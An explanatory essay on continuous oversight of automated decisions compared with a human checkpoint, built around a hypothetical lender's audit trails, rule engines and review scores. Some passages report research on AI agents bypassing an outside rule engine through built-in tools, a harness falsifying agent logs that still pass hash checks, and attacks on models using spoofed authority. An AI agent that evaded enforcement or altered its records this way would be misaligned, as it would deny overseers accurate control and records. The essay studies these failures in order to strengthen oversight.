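# Continuous Oversight of Automated Decisions Compared with a Single Human Checkpoint

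## The human checkpoint and the case for continuous oversight

Under continuous oversight, an organisation records every automated decision its software makes, uses separate software to enforce written rules, monitors the results for as long as the system runs, and asks people to examine only some of the cases. The more familiar arrangement is the human checkpoint, a step at which a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. Governments have written the checkpoint into laws on data protection, facial recognition and public administration. Critics doubt that a person in that position catches many errors, but even if they are right, it doesn't follow that continuous oversight would catch more.

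An automated decision is one about a person or a transaction that software either makes or, in practice, settles by its recommendation. A tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 illustrates the second case. It sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed it, though they kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation. The example appears in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper advises presuming that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, even if a person gives final approval.

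A hypothetical lender decides 100,000 loan applications a month. Software estimates the chance of default for each application and proposes to grant or refuse the loan. The lender employs 20 reviewers, who have 3,000 working hours a month between them. If every application must pass a human checkpoint, a reviewer has 108 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes 15 minutes, they can read only 12,000 files a month, so somebody has to choose which ones.

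### Two checks under one name

The phrase "point-in-time review" covers two checks that have little in common. At a checkpoint, a person reviews a single case, while a periodic audit examines the whole system at set intervals, such as every quarter or year.

A reviewer at the lender's checkpoint may notice that the software has misread a payslip, but she is very unlikely to notice that refusals of self-employed applicants have risen by a fifth since March, because no single file shows this. An auditor who compares thousands of past decisions can find the rise, but only at the next audit. If the fault starts the day after a quarterly audit, the lender processes close to 300,000 applications before the next one.

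Continuous oversight differs from the checkpoint in how it uses human attention, and from the periodic audit in how soon someone learns of a fault. Evidence about one difference does not apply to the other. For example, if a lender proves that its daily monitoring finds faults faster than a quarterly audit, that is not a reason to remove the people who review its decisions.

### What continuous oversight consists of

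Each application leaves an entry in an audit trail, which records what the system decided, which data it used, which version of the system was running, and who intervened. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct a decision afterwards, depends on this record. Before a decision takes effect, policy enforcement software outside the model allows, blocks or holds the action according to written rules. For example, a rule might hold every loan above a certain sum until a person has read the file.

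Monitoring compares refusals, defaults and complaints across many decisions with what the lender expects. It can reveal drift, which is a change over time in the applications, or in how they relate to repayment, that makes the model less accurate. A risk score ranks individual cases by how likely an error is or how serious it would be. In targeted review, a human examines the cases that a score or a rule selects. A score can miss kinds of error that nobody foresaw, so a careful designer also has a random sample of cases audited, whatever their scores.

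The design therefore still includes people. When the software holds an application, the targeted reviewer does the same work as a checkpoint reviewer but has more time for it. The dispute is about the other 88,000 applications, which the software does not hold.

Writers on the subject usually classify these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to a "loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines a human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision. The usual contrast is with a human on the loop, who oversees the process and can step in, and a human off the loop, who does neither. Many on-the-loop overseers also meet the paper's definition of a human in the loop, because it covers anyone able to change an individual decision. Some people use "over the loop" as a synonym for "on the loop", while others use it for those who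 set the rules and thresholds and can withdraw the system altogether. In that latter sense, the lender's continuous oversight has a reviewer in the loop who reads held files, an analyst on the loop who watches the monitoring, and a committee over the loop that decides what the software may do.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight more cleanly, by what the overseer acts on. Real-time oversight halts or overrides single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight works from aggregate data over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The human checkpoint belongs to the real-time layer, and periodic audits belong to the slower ones. They argue that effective oversight often needs all three layers. If so, an organization would usually have to choose between a checkpoint and monitoring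 only when it lacks the staff time for both.

### Where the two ideas come from

The human checkpoint comes partly from safety engineering. Designers of cockpits and control rooms long divided work between operator and machine according to what each did better, a habit that critics nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". An early sign of trouble with this approach was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators took steps that uncovered the reactor core, but an instrument had shown an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. Crootof and colleagues recount that the industry concluded the fault lay in the interaction between people and equipment. Four years later the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony that researchers still cite. A firm installs automation because it does the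 job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well, a task she thought impossible.

These warnings were decades old when lawmakers turned seriously to the human checkpoint. Meg Leta Jones argued in *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015) that policymakers still treated human and machine as separate parts, thirty years after systems engineers had begun treating them as interdependent.

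The other root is data protection law, which grew from a different concern. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive restricted automated decisions about people. Article 22 of its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives a person the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". On one reading, which Crootof and colleagues take from the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, the older rule guards against treating people as objects, as no more than the data held on them. Engineers wanted fewer accidents, but on this reading a lower error rate alone would not fulfil the rule's purpose.

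Continuous oversight comes from accounting. Auditors traditionally examined a company's books after the period had closed, which suited paper records better than systems that process transactions all day. In 1991 Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper published *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems*, about work at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Their software took figures from a running system, compared them with standards that auditors had set, and raised an alarm when the figures deviated. The same design can be applied to automated decisions, but errors can be harder to detect. Ledgers have to reconcile, so a discrepancy shows up at once. A bad loan may take a year to become apparent, and a wrongly refused applicant never gets the chance to prove the software wrong.

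### The case against the checkpoint

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents and sorted them by the kind of human involvement they require. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen require human discretion, and seven require the human contribution to be "meaningful", a word that none of them defines precisely. Green uses "human oversight" to mean judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a specific decision, so his critique covers the checkpoint but not monitoring or auditing.

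Green argues first that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. An organisation can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them, and reviewers with real discretion tend to accept wrong recommendations (automation bias) and overrule right ones. Explaining the algorithm's output, the usual remedy, can increase trust in wrong outputs. He then argues that the requirement itself does harm, because it makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame from the officials who chose the tool to the employee who used it.

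His best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, so long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies persuasively that there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some. He illustrates the shift of blame with a case in Detroit, where police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he himself said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

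Green proposes replacing the checkpoint with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision. He would forbid some uses. For the rest, the software's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in testing. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, as might be true of small standard loans, he would let software decide most cases. He warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. If an agency wants people and software to decide together, it must first show in experiments, with laypeople and then with practitioners, that the combination improves decisions. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology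 before any department may use it.

Most of this happens before launch. Green does want agencies to keep monitoring afterwards, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities, but only as a supplement. His argument counts against the checkpoint more than it supports continuous oversight, and part of it counts against both. If people judge algorithmic outputs badly, the reviewer of a held file will judge them badly too, unless more time helps. Green also holds that even a flawless checkpoint would lend respectability to tools that should not exist; a monitoring dashboard can do so just as easily.

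Crootof and colleagues are less hostile. They take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide, partly, they admit, because they disagree with one another. They object that regulators add a person to an automated process on the assumption that the strengths of the two will combine, an error they call the MABA-MABA trap. The combination also creates new failures, such as clumsy interfaces and botched handovers. US investigators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software had switched itself off less than a second before impact, formally returning control to a driver who had no time to act. Crootof and colleagues suggest regulating the whole arrangement, including training, workload and the time allowed for a decision.

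The EDPS paper develops such criticism into a list of twelve mistaken assumptions. Two concern the technology: that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers foresaw, and that it will refer unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and systems interact, including the beliefs that automation doesn't affect human judgment and that reviewers have the authority to disagree. In Poland, for example, employment advisers could formally overrule an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The last three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are in a fit state to do it, and want to achieve the safeguard's purpose.

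Advocates of targeted review have the most reason to worry about this mistaken belief about unusual cases, because their approach depends on a score or rule to pick those cases out. If the score or rule misses an unusual case, the system will not send it to anyone for review.

These three works are not fully independent. Crootof and colleagues take much of their evidence of human failure from Green's catalogue, and the EDPS cites both. The EDPS sets conditions for the checkpoint rather than concluding that it should be removed. The reviewer needs the means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to overrule and suitable motives. The EDPS also describes ways to keep reviewers alert, such as a second reader, or the fictional threats that airport scanners insert among real X-ray images. A fair test would compare continuous oversight with a checkpoint this well designed, and not only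 with one that gives the reviewer 108 seconds and a button.

### The case for the checkpoint

A human checkpoint allows someone to intervene before a decision causes harm. The EDPS treats real-time oversight as the most consequential kind for that reason. It criticises the review of samples because reviewers see a file only after the decision has taken effect, and people outside the sample may suffer undetected errors. A lender can reverse a wrongful refusal a month later, but by then the applicant may have lost the house. Continuous oversight has some of the same advantage, since it can hold a case as well as log it. For the cases it does not hold, though, it relies on somebody having anticipated the error. The slowness of human review can also be useful. Crootof and colleagues observe that regulators could curb high-frequency trading by requiring human approval of each trade.

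The applicant also gets a person who can hear reasons. Software may estimate the risk of an operation as if blood transfusions were available, when the physician knows that the patient refuses them on religious grounds. A lender's reviewer might learn that a gap in someone's income was due to a year of cancer treatment. Green, despite his criticism, accepts that decisions that depend on ethics and context call for human judgment. Some defenders go further and argue that being judged by a person is itself a form of respect, a view that the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has dismissed as anachronistic. The more modest argument values the person for being able to consider context and answer a challenge.

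That modest version is more persuasive, but many checkpoints would not meet its standard, because a reviewer who never speaks to the applicant hears no reasons. A right to contest the decision afterwards might serve the applicant better, and Crootof and colleagues list it among the alternatives to a human in the loop. Unlike a checkpoint, though, it depends on someone complaining. Green objects on practical grounds that relying on such a right leaves the work to people the decision has already hurt, many of whom lack the knowledge or the means to complain.

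A human checkpoint also attaches a named person to each decision. Crootof and colleagues think it is legitimate to hold the reviewer responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to decide. Without these, she becomes what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Continuous oversight is prone to the opposite failure. One team keeps the log, another writes the rules, a third sets the threshold for review, and none of them is responsible for the applicant's refusal. Gaube and colleagues insist that somebody assign each duty explicitly because oversight is often spread across people and organisations. A lender using continuous oversight would have to choose to make one manager responsible for the threshold, whereas a checkpoint provides a responsible person, or a scapegoat, by default.

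Part of this defence cannot be tested by counting errors. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for a human in the loop, and several of them, including protecting dignity and preserving jobs, have nothing to do with accuracy. A trial cannot refute someone who wants a human decision for its own sake, though it can measure how many more wrong decisions result from that preference.

For the roles that concern accuracy, a simple inequality compares targeted review with the checkpoint. Let *c* be the catch rate at the lender's checkpoint, the share of wrong decisions put before a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. Let *t* be the catch rate when reviewers have 15 minutes per file, and *s* the share of all wrong decisions that fall among the 12,000 files the score selects. Targeted review corrects more errors when *s* × *t* is greater than *c*. If hurried reviewers catch 20 percent of errors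 and unhurried ones catch 60 percent, the score must gather more than a third of the errors into 12 percent of the files. The inequality leaves out the good decisions that reviewers spoil and the fact that some errors do more harm than others. It also doesn't apply to the periodic audit, which is measured by detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and the alarm that reveals it. An evaluation of continuous oversight should therefore ask whether it gives better outcomes than a specific alternative for the same human effort.

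## Audit trails and automatic enforcement of rules

Suppose the lender refuses an €18,000 loan to a self-employed translator. She gave her income as €2,900 a month, but the program that reads bank statements missed the payments from a foreign client and recorded €1,900. The credit model used that figure to estimate a 31 percent chance of default, above the lender's limit of 20 percent. Because the two income figures differed so much, a rule held the case for a reviewer, who confirmed the refusal. Three weeks later the translator appeals, and somebody has to find out what went wrong.

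### What the record must hold

| Part of the record | Entry for this loan | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input data as they stood | Copy of the form and bank statements; income read as €1,900 | Did the software have the right facts? |
| Versions | Statement reader 3.1, credit model 5.2, rule set 41 | Which system produced the refusal? |
| Score | 31 percent, against a limit of 20 | How close was the decision? |
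| Rule results | R1 to R3 passed; R4 (income mismatch) held the case | Why did a person see it? |
| What the reviewer saw | Summary screen only; statements unopened | Could she have noticed the error? |
| Time and action | Four minutes; refusal confirmed | How much checking took place? |
| Reason given | "Insufficient income" | Does the letter match the calculation? |
| Appeal | Invoices from the foreign client | What did the lender learn later? |
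| Outcome | Loan granted on appeal; repayments to date | Was the refusal a mistake? |

The first row has to be a copy because the lender's customer database changes. Once a clerk has corrected the income there, an investigator who checks the database will see no apparent reason for the refusal. The reviewer's row matters because procedure and practice differ. The lender's manual may well tell reviewers to read the statements, but a reviewer might not do so. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), a framework that borrows from the way English courts examine official decisions, advises organisations to record what happens rather than what the manual prescribes.

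A version number can link to further records about the model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators would need to know which model was running, with which instructions and settings, who approved it, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, development tools and email threads. The lender using model 5.2 can store this information once and link each loan's entry to it.

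That only works if "5.2" always refers to the same thing. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software and AI models. None, by default, recorded a fingerprint of the full configuration (model, instructions, tools and settings together). Sixteen of the 27 platforms built for models and agents did assign version numbers, but somebody can change the configuration without changing the number. Azarang, an independent researcher, graded documents rather than running systems, so some platforms may do more than their manuals describe. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a supplier can also change how a service behaves without changing the model, by altering a safety filter or rerouting requests. The lender's log would still show the old version after such a change.

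### Making records hard to alter

The usual protection is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of text. Changing one character changes the hash, and there is no known practical way to find a second text that fits the same one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries for the translator's loan, with invented four-character hashes in place of the usual 64:

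```
1 | 09:14 | data copied; income 1,900      | previous: none | hash: 7c1e
2 | 09:15 | model 5.2; risk 31%; R4: hold  | previous: 7c1e | hash: b49a
3 | 09:41 | reviewer 12 confirmed refusal  | previous: b49a | hash: 2fd0
```

If an employee later raises the risk in entry 2 to 41 percent to make the refusal look safer, the entry's hash will no longer be b49a and the link from entry 3 will fail. But an employee who controls the whole file can recompute both hashes, and the forged chain will pass every check. The lender therefore needs to give the latest hash, 2fd0, to someone outside the company. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a system that keeps such a chain for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by calling other software. Kodathala concedes that without an outside copy, nobody could detect that a privileged user had rewritten the whole database. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*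 (2026) makes the same point about any log that stays under its operator's control. Even if the lender deposits a hash every night, an insider can still rewrite the day's entries before that night's deposit.

Hashes also protect false entries as well as true ones, so they don't help when the original record is wrong, as it was in the British Post Office's Horizon accounts. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by making a harness, the program that runs an AI agent and writes its log, falsify its records in 28 runs. The records from all 28 passed the hash chain's verification, although the harness had left out a reply from the model in half of the runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other half.

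A second record, which the harness did not write, worked much better. The researchers logged the traffic between harness and model separately and checked each record against the other. On one set of runs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, this detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. It also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. One widely used harness had dropped replies from its log in 19 of 28 runs, and the remaining entries looked complete. These were small programming tasks, and the researchers made most of the alterations themselves, so the detection rate may not carry over to a bank, but the reasoning does. The lender's document store keeps its own list of who opened which file, which can show that somebody ticked "statements checked" on a review screen without opening the statements.

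Zhao (2026) formalises a limit of audit logs in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. If an organisation could leave a forbidden action out of its own log without changing anyone else's records, no signature or hash on that log can prove that the organisation broke no rule, because an intact log may still be incomplete.

### Replaying a decision

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) defines replay as running a decision again under a stated configuration and comparing the result with the stored record. For an ordinary credit model, replay is mostly arithmetic, and the same data and model version should give 31 percent again if the engineers have been careful. For instance, a model that uses the age of a bank account must take the application date as an input rather than read today's date from the computer's clock. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), which replays agents' proposed actions under different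 insurance terms, adds that software must always store identical data in an identical form, or the hashes will differ.

A replay that returns 31 percent again shows that the record is sound, but not that the refusal was justified. It is more useful to replay the decision with only one input changed. If the investigator replaces the misread figure with €2,900 and the risk falls to 14 percent, the misread statement caused the refusal.

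Replay becomes harder if the program that reads the statements is a large language model. Such a model usually picks each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) tested this on 32 financial cases with a model running on local machines. With temperature at zero and a fixed version, five repetitions always gave the same action. Leaving temperature unset and varying the random seed, the number that starts the model's chance choices, lowered reproducibility to 0.91 for a single agent and 0.79 for ten agents working together. With neither setting supplied, the figures were 0.83 and 0.74. A lender that rents its model may not have these settings, since the supplier can withdraw them. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found complete consistency at temperature zero in models of seven to eight billion parameters, and less in larger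 ones.

The lender should therefore store what the model produced that morning and replay only the steps after it. Running the model a hundred more times on the translator's statements might show that it misses the foreign payments one time in five. That rate would be worth knowing, but only the stored output shows whether the model missed them in her case. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a study of agents that develop trading strategies, took this approach, keeping the model's proposal and rerunning the checks that followed. When the files were arranged by stage of work and linked to one another, a language model acting as auditor found all the evidence it was asked for, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. With the same files in no particular order, it found 43 percent of the evidence, and no decision could be replayed. The test covered only the study's own system, but the gap is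 large, and the two versions differed only in how the files were organized.

### What happened, who did it, and why

A log entry such as "Reviewer 12 confirmed refusal, 09:41" attributes an event to an account. This is weaker than attributing it to a person, because colleagues share passwords and programs can act under somebody's name. Zhao gives the example of an agent that emails a document outside a firm after a click on "confirm" in a chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the server that issues permissions has no record of permission to send that attachment to that recipient. A draft internet standard on the identity of AI agents takes the strict view that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The lender would want the reviewer's approval tied to one application and one amount, and recorded in a system that neither she nor the credit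 software can edit.

Attribution becomes harder as more parties take part. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which uses an outside tool that calls an online service. If the log shows only the last call, the investigator knows which program made it but not who started the chain of calls.

An explanation can be accurate without justifying the decision. The translator's letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason, and the model did calculate the refusal from a low income, but that income was wrong. Azarang separates traceability, which shows how things relate, from justifiability, which is whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step. Only a test of justifiability can show that a step was unwarranted. Logs also cannot show what the reviewer understood in her four minutes.

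A law firm argues in a commentary on Mondaq that logging everything "is not the same as understanding anything", because agents generate more data than any team can read. Experiments by Dai and colleagues only partly support this. Three language models identified the underlying fault in 74 to 91 percent of programming runs when they read the logs, but in at most 17 percent when they saw only the finished code. However, readers could not reliably judge how far to trust the logs. The models overstated the share of their evidence that had independent support by 18 to 55 percentage points. Human readers, voting in groups of three, noticed 37 percent of altered records.

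More data would not fix that, and it has drawbacks. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, consider a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. They argue that storing every model call and reasoning step would be impractically expensive. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* warns that an organisation can hide a problem by disclosing too much as well as too little.

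When deciding what to log, it is better to start from the questions an investigator will ask. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log omits even one field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the organisation kept the rule, however many events it contains. Zhao recommends that an organisation settle four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy, the cases and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the test for judging compliance.

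The lender might claim that in May a reviewer opened the bank statements in every case that R4 held. To check this, an auditor needs the rule engine's list of held cases and the document store's list of opened files. One held case with no opened file disproves the claim, provided the document store's list is complete. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs both lists in full, and if part of either is missing, the auditor may be unable to tell whether it is true. Zhao has not tested the method on a real organisation. The method also requires someone to foresee the question, so the lender has reason to keep the raw inputs for a time in case an investigator asks one that nobody foresaw.

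Official guidance is not yet this detailed. According to Zhao, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically but does not state which records would settle a given claim. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The draft internet standard requires seven fields in every audit entry. These include the action requested but not its details, so an entry could show that an agent sent a payment without showing how much or to whom.

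### How a rule engine works

The lender enforces its policies with a rule engine. When the credit model proposes an action, such as "refuse application 48213", the engine intercepts the proposal, looks up the relevant facts, and checks the proposal against its rules. It records the result (allow, block or hold) in the audit trail before the lender sends any letter or moves any money.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that instructing a model to follow the rules only makes a forbidden action less likely, whereas a rule engine placed between the model and the outside world can prevent it. But the model must have no way to bypass the engine. When Kodathala connected two agent programs to an outside rule engine and left their built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the engine. The lender's payment system should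 therefore reject any instruction that lacks the engine's approval.

Four of the lender's rules might read:

```
R1  IF the credit model's inputs include ethnicity, religion or health
    THEN block
R2  IF action = grant AND there is no identity document on file
    THEN block
R3  IF action = grant AND amount > 50,000
       AND no reviewer has approved this amount
    THEN hold
R4  IF action = refuse
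       AND stated income and income read differ by more than 30%
       AND no reviewer has decided the case
    THEN hold
OTHERWISE allow
```

R4 applied to the translator's application because €1,900 is 34 percent below €2,900. When the reviewer confirmed the refusal, the proposal went back to the engine, R4 no longer applied, and the letter went out. Given the record of her case, R4's last condition could be tightened to "no reviewer has opened the statements", although a reviewer can open a statement without reading it.

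When rules overlap, their order can change the outcome. A proposal to grant €60,000 to someone without an identity document matches both R2 and R3, so an engine that stops at the first match would block or hold it depending on which rule comes first. Testing every rule and applying the strictest result is safer, and it lets the system record the result of every rule. In Kodathala's system, a policy for one user takes precedence over the policy for the whole workspace, so an exception can loosen a general rule. *Agentao* (2026), a design for controlling agents, runs certain safety checks before all ordinary rules so that no later permission can cancel them.

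Each change to the rules needs a new version number. If the engine holds an application under rule set 41 and a reviewer releases it under rule set 42, the engine should test the application again and record both results. Approvals should also expire. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules for agents. In that system, an approval covers a single attempt, so a retry needs a new one. The words "this amount" in R3 are a related safeguard. Without them, a reviewer's approval of €60,000 could cover €80,000.

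*NOMOS* also stores the sentence of the written policy beside each rule, so a compliance officer who cannot program can check that the two match. Engineers can then test the rule with amounts just below, at and just above its limit. They can also test a whole new rule set by running it on last month's applications without enforcing it. Suppose the lender wants to tighten R4 from 30 percent to 10, and the trial shows that the change would hold 9,000 more applications. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 2,250 of the reviewers' 3,000 hours.

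If the engine stops responding, the lender can let decisions through unchecked, stop them all, or hold them until it is running again. Holding them is better. Security engineers usually prefer to deny whatever they can't check, and Kodathala's system refuses any tool that its policy doesn't mention, but a lender can't treat refusal as safe because a wrongful refusal is one of the harms it is trying to prevent. At 100,000 applications a month, a four-hour failure leaves a queue of about 550, which the engine can work through once it restarts.

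A silent failure is more dangerous. If a programmer renames the field "ethnicity" to "ethnic_group", R1 may never match again, and every application will pass. The lender can guard against this by regularly sending the engine invented applications that break each rule, and raising an alarm if one gets through.

### What rules catch and what they miss

Rules work well when the forbidden thing is easy to state, such as a missing document, an amount over a limit, or a banned category of data. Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 language models, using text falsely attributed to somebody with authority. Among the models tested in full, the weakest refused only 38 percent of the attacks. With the rule engine in place, none of the attacks succeeded against any model. In a separate set of simulated banking tasks, the engine blocked all seven actions that attackers had induced, including payments,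 but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. It added at most 0.03 milliseconds to each decision. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking a bad action can also help an agent finish its work when the action would have corrupted data that the agent needed later.

These results are strong, but Kodathala wrote both the engine and the attack scenarios, and the attacks involved people acting without permission. A bank's credit model has permission to refuse loans, so if it overestimates the risk of lending to translators, each refusal still complies with all four rules.

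Even an exact rule can give the wrong result if it receives the wrong facts. If the statement reader had recorded €2,200 instead of €1,900, the gap would have been 24 percent and R4 would have let the refusal through. Some rule engines get their facts from a language model, which may introduce errors. *VeriGuard* (2025) uses one to fill in the values that its rules test. *ActGov* (2026) uses one for certain facts but does not let it make the final judgment.

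A sequence of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. Three loans of €20,000 to the same person each pass R3, though together they exceed its limit. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that an engine can enforce a rule about earlier steps only if it takes those steps into account. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends this to several agents, so a rule can depend on what another agent did.

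Discrimination through correlated data is the hardest case. R1 keeps ethnicity out of the model, but the model may use the applicant's district. Suppose the model refuses 30 percent of applications from one district and 10 percent from everywhere else, and that 70 percent of one ethnic group and 20 percent of another live in that district. The model will then refuse 24 percent of the first group and 14 percent of the second, and R1 will never block anything. Banning the district as well may only make the model rely on another correlated field. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* recommends recording which stand-in measures the designers chose and why, which would let an investigator question the choice. To find the disparity, though, an analyst has to know the applicants' ethnicity and compare refusals across thousands of them.

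### Privacy and the records of other companies

The lender would thus have to collect information that its own rule forbids the model to use. It can store ethnicity separately and give access only to the analyst, but thieves or curious employees may still reach it. The audit trail poses the same problem on a larger scale because it holds copies of bank statements for 100,000 applications a month, as well as a minute-by-minute account of how the reviewers work.

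Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, cite research showing that times and details of activity can be enough to identify a user even when names are removed. Zhao advises keeping only the fields that the test for a claim requires, and limiting who can access them and how long they are stored. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes keeping sensitive content private and giving outsiders only its hash. A hash can still reveal something short, such as a date of birth, because anyone can hash every possible date and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to the content before hashing prevents this.

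Deletion seems to conflict with a chain that nobody may alter. Kodathala's solution is to encrypt the personal content and erase it on request, leaving the entry in place. The chain can remain valid if each entry's hash covers a fingerprint of the content rather than the content itself. The lender can still prove that it made a decision at 09:15 under model 5.2, but can no longer replay the decision or discover that the income was wrong. If it deletes the translator's statements after two weeks, it cannot check them when she appeals in the third week. A sensible storage period would last at least as long as the time allowed for appeals, and longer for a sample of cases if the lender wants to learn from loans that fail after a year.

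Several companies may hold parts of the record. The lender might buy its statement reader from one firm and its credit histories from another, and run its model on a third firm's computers. Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep logs across such distributed systems and could not see what outside suppliers did with their data. Rao and colleagues also report, from their literature review, that privacy promises to business customers may prevent a supplier from sharing its logs at all.

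If every supplier attached a shared case number to its entries, an investigator could at least match them. Ojewale and colleagues propose common identifiers and event formats that remain useful when some companies reveal only part of their records. Srikumar and Nguyen want an industry-wide format for recording which model and tools an agent used and which data it read, with limits on access and storage built in from the start. The lender can write these requirements into its contracts without waiting for an industry standard.

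Having several suppliers also helps, because the firm that sold the credit history has its own record of the request, which the lender cannot edit. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the model supplier's stored copy of every call matched the researchers' outside ledger exactly. If the translator's case reached a court, the suppliers' logs could provide an independent second record, which the lender's own hash chain cannot.

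## Risk scores and the choice of cases for human review

Rule R4 held the translator's application because two income figures differed by more than 30 percent. A rule gives only a yes or a no, so the lender needs a risk score to rank the month's 100,000 applications by how much they deserve a reviewer's time.

The credit model's 31 percent estimates the applicant's chance of default, whereas a risk score for review estimates the chance that the decision is wrong. A high chance of default doesn't mean a case needs review, since an applicant with a 90 percent chance of default is an easy case to decide. The default estimate still has legal weight, because the EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A decision is wrong if a careful reviewer with the right facts would reverse it. By that test, a loan that goes unpaid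 may still have been right to grant, because the lender knowingly accepts a default risk of up to 20 percent.

Policy writers also use "risk" in a broader sense. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, sort whole systems by risk and match each class to a form of human involvement. For example, they recommend monitoring with occasional intervention for fraud detection, and real-time human judgment for software that supports clinical decisions. This can help a bank decide whether its loan software needs human reviewers, but the bank must still choose which files they review.

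### What the score measures

A risk score can measure how uncertain the model is, how likely the decision is to be wrong, or how much harm to expect from the decision. The choice of measure can change which file a reviewer reads first, as three invented applications show.

| Application | Estimated default risk (limit: 20%) | Chance that the decision is wrong | Cost if it is wrong | Expected harm |
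|---|---|---|---|---|
| €600 for a phone, refused | 20.1% | 15% | €100 | €15 |
| The translator's €18,000, refused | 31% | 40% | €2,000 | €800 |
| €150,000 for a workshop, granted | 9% | 3% | €50,000 | €1,500 |

A score based on uncertainty puts the phone loan first, because its estimate is almost on the limit and a tiny change in the data would reverse the decision. A score for the chance of error puts the translator first. Her estimate is far from the limit, but the mismatch between her income figures suggests that the model used a wrong number. A score for expected harm, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause, puts the workshop first, although that decision is probably right.

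Uncertainty is the easiest of these to measure because it needs only the model. A program can send a large language model the same question 20 times and count how many answers agree, a measure researchers call self-consistency. Estimating the chance of error requires past decisions that someone has checked, so that a second model can learn what the mistakes have in common. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* argues that estimating when a model errs can matter as much as its average performance, and offers two algorithms for learning a score that does this.

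Estimating expected harm also requires deciding whose losses count. A lender that counts only its own money will value a wrongful refusal at the lost interest, so wrongful refusals will rank low even when the applicant could lose a home. The practice of weighting errors dates back at least to Chow (1957), who wrote about machines that read printed characters and gave separate weights to different kinds of error, to rejected characters and to correct readings.

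### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often errors occur. Among 1,000 decisions with a 5 percent score, about 50 should be wrong. To check this, the lender can group reviewed decisions by score and count the errors in each group.

A calibrated risk score can still be useless for choosing which cases to review. If 2,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong, a score of 2 percent for every file is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers have no reason to read one file before another. The uniform score may also hide a difference between groups. Suppose self-employed people make up a tenth of applicants and the software gets 11 percent of their cases wrong, against 1 percent of everyone else's. The average is still 2 percent, so a check on the whole month would not reveal the difference.

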